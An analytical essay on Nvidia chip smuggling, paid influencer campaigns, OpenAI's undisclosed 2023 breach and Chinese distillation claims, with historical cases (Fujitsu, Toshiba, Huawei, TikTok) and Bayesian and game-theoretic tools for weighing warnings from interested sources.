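The hardest case for Nvidia is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* says that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had any ties to China after The New York Times reported that it might be helping Chinese companies get the chips. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed had sent about $12 billion of processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025, a figure repeated in La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026). Culper had put total purchases by Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate over three years at $4.8 billion. At least one of these figures is very wrong, unless Megaspeed also got chips from somewhere else.

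Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November over an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspect of working for China. Beijing denies the allegation. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. He told senators that he never gave her confidential information and that Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips. He also said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

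Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* quotes Jensen Huang's written statement that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. Investigators can trace shipments to find out whether chips reached China, but they will need Nvidia's internal records to find out what it believed. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, demanded at the hearing that Nvidia preserve all of those records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

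Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, but it opposed a law requiring such checks. On 30 November, the day before Huang's first hearing, it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its tracking tool. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) describes this as a change for Huang after years of lobbying against strict controls. Nvidia's interest had also changed, because Congress was considering the Chip Security Act and other tough bills, and a company that already tracks its chips can argue that a law is unnecessary.

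### Who paid for the posts

Model Republic published its investigation into posts by more than 80 influencers on 16 November, while Huang was out of his job. Philip Dowdell, who wrote it, inferred from the influencers' links that they had "likely" been paid.

These links usually sent readers through a tracking site called mycreator.studio before they reached the article. Each link carried codes for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the final web addresses named the marketing company Urban Legend as the source of the visit. Dowdell also found an archived copy of Urban Legend's software from December 2023, which included the company's terms for paying influencers for results such as clicks and sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred tracked links posted an invitation to join the scheme and get paid.

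This is strong evidence that the influencers had a commercial arrangement with Urban Legend. It doesn't prove that all of them were paid, because someone whose followers never clicked might have earned nothing, and it doesn't identify the client. Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, which most often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's policy on China and chips. One unsigned article praised the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours of publication. That speed suggests somebody planned the promotion in advance.

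TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* reports that the investigation found no conclusive evidence connecting Nvidia to the arrangements and could not establish who paid for each campaign. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Urban Legend declined to comment to Model Republic. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports that the influencers' new links began to run through a different domain the day after Dowdell contacted Urban Legend. It also says that two dark-money groups paid for everything, which is more than Dowdell had claimed.

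Model Republic also has a side in this argument. Its publisher, The Midas Project, is an American nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, and many of the posts attacked people who share its views. That matters less than usual because Dowdell published his data and anyone can follow the links.

An earlier Model Republic report had weaker evidence. It described near-identical posts by influencers against the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to tighten control of chip exports. Two of the posts had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". The Daily Caller News Foundation noted no direct evidence of a paid campaign. The influencers may have copied from the same text, but people often copy political messages without being paid.

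### Officials, customers and universities

Officials who want a trade deal have a reason to treat a security threat as negotiable. In June 2025, Washington and Beijing agreed on a draft framework in which the United States would relax technology controls and China would relax its limits on rare-earth metal exports, according to TRT Global's *Nvidia akan memulai kembali penjualan chip AI H20 ke China*. The following month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended resuming H20 sales to China by saying the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest chip. This was true but didn't address Anthropic's objection that the H20 was very good at generating text.

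Trump had other interests in Nvidia. He acknowledged that he wanted Huang back partly because the stock market was falling. Huang had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and The New Republic, a magazine openly hostile to the president, reports in *Trump Successfully Begs for Jensen Huang’s Return* that Trump's own stake in Nvidia has grown enormously. Trump said his administration had assured the company that Huang's return raised no national security concerns, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. That assurance went further than the evidence. The attorney general said that same month that the FBI was still investigating Alice Huang and the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her.

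Companies that build on cheap Chinese models, such as Airbnb and the maker of Cursor, would rather not hear that those models contain stolen work. Their claims about cost are easy to check by comparing prices, but prices don't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, and a company that only downloaded the model wouldn't know.

Universities may lose students, staff and research partners if the government treats Chinese researchers as likely spies, so they too have a reason to stress the benefits of openness. Those benefits are real, and Lohn also argued for openness when he told Congress's commission that America should welcome foreign researchers. But universities don't hold OpenAI's or Anthropic's model weights, so their experience is more useful for judging how ideas spread than whether a frontier developer can keep out a state hacker.

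### Beijing's reply

Chinese developers accused of distillation want to avoid sanctions and keep their customers abroad. Their government shares these aims and wants the world to see China's progress as homegrown. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026, the state newspaper Global Times responded with *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions, and the article mainly quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributed the claims to "technological hegemony anxiety" and accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder.

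Tian is right that developers everywhere use distillation. His claim that Chinese companies advanced through lawful data doesn't address the charge that Alibaba used nearly 25,000 false accounts. Alibaba could help settle the matter by explaining where its training data came from. The article also accuses Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly, although Anthropic made its accusation in a letter. The only lawsuit Chen and Zhang describe is one that authors brought against Anthropic for using their books. The company agreed to settle it for $1.5 billion.

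Two weeks earlier, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, had covered Wired's report on Build American AI, the group behind the $5,000 videos about China. Its article *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) gets the main facts right, including the price and the sample script, which match other accounts of Wired's investigation. But it claims that the super PAC behind the group had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, when the super PAC's main committee had reported about $75 million by the end of March. It also doesn't mention that some influencers, according to IBTimes UK, turned the work down because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China.

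People's Daily then presents the videos as an extension of an official American effort to exaggerate the Chinese threat. Its evidence, that the scripts resemble government reports, is weak because a marketing agency can pick up the government's language from the news without anyone in Washington asking it to.

People's Daily argues more broadly that "threat inflation" helps American companies win export controls and lighter regulation. Abiri and other critics outside the Chinese government have argued much the same. Beijing's approval is not a reason to reject the argument, since whether marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 a video doesn't depend on who repeats the story. But Beijing's interests do affect which stories it repeats, and People's Daily has far more reason to publicise Americans who exaggerate the threat from China than evidence that the threat is real.

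### The break-in that OpenAI kept quiet

Frontier developers warn about China, but they also have reasons to make their own security sound better than it is. Strong protection costs money and slows research, and a developer that admits to a break-in may lose customers or attract regulators.

The 2023 break-in at OpenAI, which Toner mentioned to senators, is an example. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* reports that executives decided not to announce the break-in publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The New York Times made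 it public in July 2024.

The executives' reason accounts only for harm to customers' privacy, but the hacker had taken know-how, which is one of the things American officials fear China will steal. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the break-in and didn't think the hacker had links to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but the FBI was the agency best placed to check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, was worried enough by the break-in to send the board a memo.

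OpenAI was much quicker to complain about distillation than to disclose an intrusion. It raised distillation privately with officials soon after DeepSeek released R1. Complaining about dishonest customers is less embarrassing than admitting that someone broke in. One concealed intrusion confirms that a developer may keep quiet about a break-in, though it can't show how many others there have been.

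Newspapers ran the same story under different headlines. The Star's headline mentioned fears that "others" could steal from OpenAI, while the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), named China, which nobody had connected to the break-in.

Developers don't always play down their weaknesses. In August 2026, about three months before selling shares to the public, Anthropic admitted that its security fell short against state hackers. The admission is credible because it could put off customers and investors. Anthropic also said that its competitors fell short, which made the admission less damaging.

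## Earlier campaigns against foreign technology firms

Many claims about Chinese AI theft are too recent to judge. Americans have accused foreign technology companies of endangering national security before, and more evidence is now available about those earlier cases. Two of the best-known cases involve companies from Japan, an American ally, and two involve companies from China. In all four, some of those who pressed the accusation stood to gain from it.

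### Fujitsu and Fairchild

In October 1986 the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu offered about $200 million for 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a struggling Californian chip company whose former employees had founded Intel and several other chipmakers. Commerce secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Pentagon official Stephen Bryen feared that Japan would take over an industry the American military needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987), though nobody accused Fujitsu of stealing anything.

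The most specific worry was about the NSA, which relied on supercomputers made by the American company Cray. Cray bought a vital kind of chip from both Fairchild and Fujitsu, and Fujitsu also made supercomputers. If Fujitsu had bought Fairchild, Cray would have depended on a competitor for those chips. That concern was reasonable, but other facts made the security case look weaker. Fairchild did no classified work directly, and it had belonged to a French-controlled company since 1979. One Pentagon official called the national security issue "a red herring", and another, Richard Armitage, thought Fujitsu would bring useful technology to Fairchild.

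American chipmakers had a lot to gain from stopping Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild. Japanese companies had raised their share of one important market for memory chips from 5 percent to 90 percent in four years. Fairchild's chief executive, Donald Brooks, said Robert Noyce of Intel and Wilfred Corrigan of LSI Logic had tried to block the sale, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Brooks wasn't neutral either, since he wanted the sale to go through. Charles Sporck, who ran National Semiconductor, had also objected publicly. In August 1987 his company bought Fairchild for $122 million (Los Angeles Times, 1987), about half the roughly $250 million at which Fujitsu's offer had valued the whole company.

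The government never formally blocked Fujitsu, because it had no clear legal power to do so. Opponents instead raised antitrust questions to slow the Justice Department's review. One later admitted that he didn't think there had ever been an antitrust problem. Fujitsu gave up in March 1987, before any agency reached a decision. Regulators then cleared National's purchase about a month after National announced its bid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild*.

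The dispute also led to a law. *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006) explains that in 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security, even though the Reagan administration had been unlikely to block the disputed takeover.

Nobody can know whether Fujitsu would have cut off Cray's chip supply, because the sale never happened. The admission about antitrust shows that some opponents used an argument they didn't believe, but the NSA's worry may still have been sincere.

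### Toshiba Machine

The accusation against Toshiba Machine was much more concrete. The company, a subsidiary of Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had supplied control equipment. Smoother propellers make less noise, so American officials said the sale had made Soviet submarines harder to find. The sale also broke the rules of CoCom, through which Japan and Western countries limited exports to the Soviet bloc.

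King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, the US Defense Department worked it out after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter. In the other, an employee of a Japanese trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine before reporting them to CoCom. If the second account is right, the first accuser was telling the truth despite having a terrible motive.

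Several groups in Washington found the accusation useful. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account in the CIA's journal by an officer who worked on the case, says many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. The Pentagon's export-control office was also fighting a House proposal to loosen its rules, and members of Congress were angry about the trade deficit with Japan. Toshiba hired lobbyists to seek milder treatment, and American companies that expected to lose millions opposed a ban on its products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987).

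Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. The Senate voted 92 to 5 for an import ban. The final law, passed in August 1988, banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years but only barred its parent company, Toshiba, from US government contracts, so Toshiba could still sell to American consumers.

There is no serious doubt that the sale happened. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* describes how Toshiba Machine passed the equipment off as simple hole-boring devices and showed Soviet visitors its full capabilities only when the plant was deserted. Company officials admitted falsifying documents. A Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software, because the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. The fine was about $15,700, according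 to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

The size of the damage was much less certain, with estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that one congressman told Japan's trade minister the US Navy would need 30 more submarines at $1 billion each. American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. The Soviet Victor III submarine had already surprised the US Navy with its quietness, and the first one went to sea in 1978, several years before the machines arrived. But its propellers still made detectable noise at low frequencies, which the new machines could help reduce. The sale probably helped the Soviet navy, but it can't explain all of the improvement in quietness.

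Toshiba said in its own report that French equipment had already been in the Soviet Union (the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). This finding served Toshiba's interests, but Norwegian investigators partly supported it. They found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, all with Kongsberg controls, and that some had helped to make submarine propellers (the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*).

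A second charge was never as well established. In August 1987 the CIA told officials it had strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company had been passing microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied it. Colin Powell, then a senior White House security official, reportedly left a briefing unconvinced, and a Pentagon official said the CIA should report only what it could prove in court. That rule would have let the agency warn of very little, because much good intelligence doesn't meet a court's standard of proof.

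### Huawei

The 1988 law strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government panel that had argued over Fairchild. In February 2011 the panel's objections led Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment, to give up technology it had bought from 3Leaf, an American server company. Huawei responded with an open letter inviting the US government to investigate it, and the House Intelligence Committee then investigated the company.

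The committee reported in October 2012 that Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese competitor, "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence". A company that supplies a phone network often services and updates it for years, so the committee feared that Beijing could use Huawei to listen to calls or shut the network down. It complained that Huawei had been evasive about its finances and its links to the Communist Party. It also mentioned odd incidents involving Chinese equipment at American companies, but put its more sensitive evidence in a secret annex. The public report didn't document any case of Huawei spying for China. Reuters reported that month that a White House review had found no clear evidence of such spying, though it had found Huawei's equipment vulnerable to hackers.

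Cisco, an American competitor of Huawei in network equipment, had been spreading the same fear. The Washington Post reported in October 2012 that Cisco had circulated a seven-page presentation called "Huawei & National Security", which said that fear of Huawei was spreading around the world. Cisco plainly wanted Huawei's customers, but it also had a real grievance. It had sued Huawei in 2003 for copying its software and dropped the case only after Huawei agreed to change its products.

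Huawei's main Western competitors, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, probably gained the most from later bans on its mobile equipment. Yet Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, lobbied against Sweden's ban because he feared that China would punish his company, which did a lot of business there.

The American measures became much stronger after 2018. Congress stopped federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment, and in May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. Congress later provided about $5 billion, in two stages, to help small American carriers remove Chinese equipment. Britain at first let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G networks, but in July 2020 it ordered carriers to remove the equipment by the end of 2027. The government's main stated reason was that new American sanctions on chips would force Huawei to use parts that Britain couldn't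 properly check. It didn't claim to have caught Huawei spying.

Britain had unusually good evidence about Huawei's equipment. Since 2010 a centre in Banbury, whose staff held British security clearances, had examined the company's products. The centre's oversight board, led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in March 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. One piece of software contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption toolkit, which would make it very hard to confirm that engineers had fixed every known flaw. But the board reported that the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

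These findings are credible partly because Huawei paid for the centre, so its staff had no obvious reason to make the products look worse than they were. The findings support the claim that Huawei's equipment was risky, but the risk came from bad engineering that any capable hacker might exploit. Sloppy code also makes it hard to rule out sabotage, since a deliberate flaw can look like an accidental one.

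In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel described documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about an operation called Shotgiant. The NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen to look for links between the company and the Chinese army, and to learn how to spy on other countries through the equipment Huawei sold them. The published documents don't show whether it found such links. But the NSA considered Huawei's equipment a useful way into foreign networks, which is a good reason to think Chinese intelligence would too.

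Bloomberg reported the most serious later allegation in December 2021. Former security officials said that in 2012 Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update on an Australian phone network. The code had reportedly recorded data and sent it to China before deleting itself. Huawei denied the story, and Bloomberg found no evidence that the company's leaders knew of the attack. If the officials were right, the House committee's central fear had come true the year it published its report. Outsiders can't check their account because the technical evidence isn't public.

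### TikTok

TikTok's critics said Beijing could force the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to hand over personal data about 170 million American users or secretly change which videos they saw.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and competes with TikTok for users and advertising, paid for part of the campaign against TikTok. In March 2022 The Washington Post reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn the public against the app. The firm placed opinion articles and letters in local newspapers and promoted stories about dangerous trends among teenagers. Some of these stories were misleading, because rumours of the supposed trends had begun on Facebook. In an internal email, one of the firm's directors wanted to present TikTok as "the real threat", especially as a foreign-owned app. Meta replied that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny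 that matched their success.

TikTok also had wealthy backers. Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor who opposed a ban, co-founded the American trading firm Susquehanna, which owned a large stake in ByteDance.

In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025 or see the app banned. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. It relied on the danger to users' data and did not consider the government's secret evidence. The justices accepted the government's judgement that China might take the data and thought that risk was enough to justify the law, without finding that China had already done so. The government had told a lower court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

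The best public evidence of misuse came from ByteDance, which admitted in December 2022 that employees had looked at journalists' data while trying to find out who was leaking company information. The abuse was serious and made the company's promises about data harder to believe, but it served the company's own purposes.

President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the law. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app's data and security, with Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX holding 15 percent each. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. Meta had helped fund the warnings about the app, but its competitor kept operating and gained powerful American owners.

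### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Main charge | Some who could gain | Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Dependence on Japanese chips | American chipmakers | Political pressure; bid withdrawn | Never tested |
| Toshiba Machine | Illegal sale that made submarines quieter | Pentagon officials, critics of Japan | Export ban, prosecution, sanctions | Sale admitted; damage disputed |
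| Huawei | Equipment open to Chinese spying | Cisco, Ericsson, Nokia | Bans and sanctions | Poor security confirmed; spying alleged |
| TikTok | Chinese access to data and control of content | Meta | Forced sale | Company misuse admitted; state misuse not shown |

Commercial interests were involved in all four cases, but some of the charges held up much better than others. Nobody could have judged whether Huawei's software was secure from the fact that Cisco wanted Huawei's customers, or whether the milling machines were in Leningrad from the fact that the Pentagon wanted more submarines.

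The charge against Toshiba Machine was easier to settle than those against Fujitsu, Huawei and TikTok because it was about something the company had already done. The others were largely about what a company might do if its government asked. A country can sensibly guard against that possibility even if it never happens, but then the public may never learn whether the warning was right.

Four cases can't show how often accusations like these are true. These cases are famous partly because they led to sanctions, new laws or a collapsed sale, and accusations that officials quietly investigated and dropped are much harder to find. Estimating the rate would require a list of all such accusations, including the ones that came to nothing.

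## Whether an interest in the claim weakens the evidence for it

Most people can't inspect Huawei's code or Anthropic's account records, so they have to decide how far to believe somebody who can. It is reasonable for them to consider what that person gains, even though a claim can be true when the person making it has a motive. For example, Cisco wanted Huawei's customers, and Huawei's software did turn out to be insecure.

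### The case for discounting a warning

According to the incentive critique, a threat claim deserves less trust because the people making it benefit from it. In the crude version, fear of China must be baseless because developers profit from it.

The argument for discounting these warnings is much stronger when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. If the threat were small, developers would still want chip controls, agencies would still want access to new models, and think tanks with money to study Chinese espionage would still publish papers about it. Congressional committees would still invite the most worried experts. The public would hear roughly the same warnings, so it can learn little from them about how large the threat is. The experts' sincerity doesn't solve this problem, because donors and committees may have picked them for their views. The companies and agencies that give the warnings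 also hold most of the evidence that could settle the matter.

The usual objection to discounting a claim because its proponents gain from it is that doing so commits the genetic fallacy. IU Pressbooks' *Arguments X* defines the fallacy as arguing that a claim is true or false "solely because of its origin". In one of its examples, a person refuses to believe a Wall Street Journal report on tax cuts on the grounds that the paper always repeats what Republicans want. Philosophers of science make a related distinction between how somebody arrives at an idea and what justifies it. For example, a chemist can get a hypothesis from a dream and then confirm it in the laboratory. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* discusses this distinction with reference to Hans Reichenbach.

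The objection defeats the crude critique, that the threat isn't real because the people warning of it stand to gain. It is much less effective against the better critique, that their warnings are poor evidence of the threat, whether or not it is real.

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, explain when an appeal to bias is legitimate. In their example, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are greatly exaggerated, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company, which she hadn't mentioned. They think Bob's point is a good contribution because Wilma's interest gives the others a reason to ask for more than her word. She can still supply that evidence, for instance by citing an investigation by an independent agency. Bob goes wrong only if he treats her directorship as ending the discussion. They think appeals to bias are most useful when hard evidence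 runs out and people have to rely on witnesses or authorities. This is usually the case with claims about Chinese espionage.

They also noticed that Bob could still attack Wilma if she changed sides. If she said acid rain was a serious problem, he could call her a hypocrite for working in coal. Similarly, when Anthropic warns about Chinese hackers, critics can say it wants chip controls, and if it kept quiet, they could say it was hiding poor security. Critics who would hold either choice against the company aren't learning anything from what it does.

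Some of what an interested person says can be judged without trusting them. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that people often accept an argument's premises on the speaker's word, and that a motive to be dishonest undermines that support. Such a motive doesn't affect premises that listeners can check for themselves, or whether the conclusion follows. Anthropic argued that the H20 chip was good at generating text and that this mattered for training. An engineer could test the first claim and assess the second without knowing that Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

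### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule makes the incentive critique more precise. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely a reader thought the threat was before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are how likely it should seem afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the warning is if the threat is real than if it isn't.

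In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a threat is real, or odds of 1 to 4. A disinterested expert would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.3 if it weren't. The expert's warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. A lobbyist would also warn with probability 0.9 if the threat were real, but with probability 0.8 if it weren't. The lobbyist's warning has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so it raises the reader's estimate from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

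The lobbyist's interest removes nearly all of the warning's value as evidence, but it doesn't make the threat less likely than it seemed before the warning. A reader who put the threat at 20 percent would be wrong to lower that to 5 percent because a lobbyist is worried. A warning counts against a threat only if the source is more likely to give it when the threat is unreal. That could occasionally happen, since a developer whose weights had been stolen might keep quiet out of embarrassment while competitors that had avoided theft kept talking about it.

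An interest doesn't always lower the ratio. Suppose a busy academic would warn with probability 0.3 if the threat were real and 0.1 if it weren't. A company with money at stake might pay more attention and speak up more often in both cases, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The ratio is 3 for each source. A warning is weaker evidence when the source would be nearly as likely to give it without a real threat, and a financial interest alone doesn't show how likely that is.

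An interested party is also less likely to invent a detailed claim than a vague one. Anyone can say, with little risk of embarrassment, that China wants American models. Anthropic takes a bigger risk when it says that three named companies used about 24,000 accounts, because the companies could produce records that contradict it. The detailed claim therefore has a higher likelihood ratio.

### When talk is cheap

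Economists call communication cheap talk when lying carries no direct penalty and the listener can't verify what the speaker says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from it. In the model, a well-informed sender talks to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender won't reveal the exact truth, only a range that contains it. Communication can be more informative when the two want more similar things.

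In a made-up case, a danger could be anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. An official wants to match spending to the danger. A developer knows the true figure and always wants the official to spend one point more. If the official believed the developer's figures, the developer would add one to them. The official would learn to subtract one, the developer would start adding two, and soon the exact figures would mean nothing.

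But the developer can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 3. If it says "low", the official spends 1.5, the middle of the range from 0 to 3. If it says "high", the official spends 6.5. When the danger is 2, the developer would like 3, and 1.5 is closer to that than 6.5, so it tells the truth. When the danger is 5, it would like 6, so it truthfully says "high". When the danger is exactly 3, it would like 4, which is halfway between the two amounts, so it has no preference.

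If the developer wanted 2.5 points too much instead of one, the cut-off would fall to zero and the official would learn nothing. In a model this simple, the official would also learn nothing if the developer wanted as much spending as possible whatever the danger. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the sender's messages convey nothing if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

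This is a reason to distrust precise figures from interested people more than their general claims. When Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said that without distillation the American lead could have been "a year to 18 months", a cautious listener might conclude that distillation matters a good deal, but disregard the specific number of months. Statements against interest are also worth noticing, because in the example the developer's "low" narrows the danger to a range of three points, while its "high" leaves a range of seven.

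### Facts that a source can hide but not invent

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which people may withhold information but can't lie about it, as ends of a continuum. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed disclosure using a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising.

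A salesman's self-interest can lead him to disclose even the bad news, because a sensible buyer will ask why he is silent. A salesman with an excellent product will certainly show his data, so silence means that the product is less than excellent. Knowing this, a salesman with a fairly good product will show his data too, so that buyers don't confuse his product with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to an average product, and so on down. In the end the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything, and the buyer learns the truth.

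By this logic, readers should be suspicious when an agency accuses China and shows no evidence. But the result assumes that the sender always has the information, that the audience knows this, and that disclosure has no downside for the sender, according to a Duke University (2025) course. An intelligence agency can lose a source by disclosing its evidence. Developers also have innocent reasons to keep account records private, since publishing them could expose customers' data and teach distillers how to avoid detection. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence than the salesman's. A developer could reduce these risks by showing the records to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, so refusing even that would be more suspicious.

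Silence can be a sign of confidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. The restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, perhaps because their customers already trusted their hygiene. An agency with a strong reputation may likewise feel little need to explain itself, but a reader can't easily tell whether it is silent because it is confident or because it lacks evidence.

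A source's motives matter much less if others can check the evidence. A genuine internal email is just as genuine when a competitor leaks it as when a whistleblower does, though the competitor may have left out the reply. A court finding has already withstood a challenge from the other side's lawyers. Actions that require a sacrifice are also more credible. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, partly to improve its security, is better evidence that it takes theft seriously than a speech would be, since a speech requires almost no sacrifice. But the delay only shows what Anthropic believes, and Anthropic may be wrong about China.

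Admissions against interest are persuasive because people rarely make them falsely. Elon Musk had little to gain by testifying that his company had distilled OpenAI's models, and Anthropic had little to gain by conceding that its security fell short against state hackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would make such a concession with probability 0.2 if its security were poor and 0.02 if it were good. The concession would be 10 times as likely if security were poor, even though most developers with poor security would say nothing. An admission adds little evidence if the facts are already public, as they largely were when Jensen Huang conceded that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China.

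### When interested parties disagree

A reader may not need disinterested sources if the interested ones want opposite things. Nvidia has an incentive to find errors in Anthropic's claims about smuggling, and Anthropic has one to find errors in Nvidia's denials. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) tests the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant facts. It finds that competition isn't generally enough if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, but can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one of the conditions, which is that whatever the truth is, someone who can prove it must want it known.

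Chip smuggling comes close to meeting that condition, because prosecutors, short sellers and Nvidia's critics all want to expose it, and shipments leave records. Distillation partly meets it, since the developers want people to know about the false accounts and have records of them.

Competition between interested parties probably won't reveal whether model weights have been stolen, because the hackers, the developer and any agency that knew about a theft could all have reasons to keep quiet. A rival developer would be glad to publicise the theft but would have no way of knowing about it. If there had been no theft, developers and Beijing would be happy to say so, but nobody can easily prove that a file was never copied. The public argument could therefore go on for years without settling whether anyone has stolen a frontier model.

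### Why a repeated claim counts once

A second warning should raise a reader's confidence only if it adds new evidence. Suppose two experts investigate separately, and each warning has a ratio of 3. The reader can multiply the ratios to get 9, which raises the 20 percent from the earlier example to about 69 percent. But if the second expert only read the first one's report and passed it on, the second warning would have come whether the first was right or wrong. Its ratio is therefore 1, and the reader should stay at the 43 percent reached after the first warning.

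An agency that repeats a company's data without checking them is in the second expert's position. The joint advisory of September 2026 seems to take several points about distillation from Anthropic. To use invented numbers again, if the NSA would have repeated those points with probability 0.9 if they were true and 0.6 if they were false, its endorsement multiplies the odds that they are true by 1.5. This is still useful evidence, but weaker than a ratio of 3.

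Newspaper coverage of the advisory adds evidence about whether the distillation took place only if reporters have found something new. Reuters reporters did so by reviewing Chinese academic papers and patents, and their evidence comes from people who had no wish to help Anthropic.

Warnings from interested sources can add up if the sources are independent. Ten such warnings, each with the lobbyist's exact ratio of 1.125, have a combined ratio of about 3.2, slightly more than that of one warning from the disinterested expert. In practice, ten lobbyists who warn about China have probably read the same reports and talked to one another, so their warnings together are weaker evidence than that.

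### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have tried to measure how much a sponsor's interest affects results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The risk ratios below show how often each outcome occurred in the industry studies relative to the others, so 1.27 means 27 percent more often.

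| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
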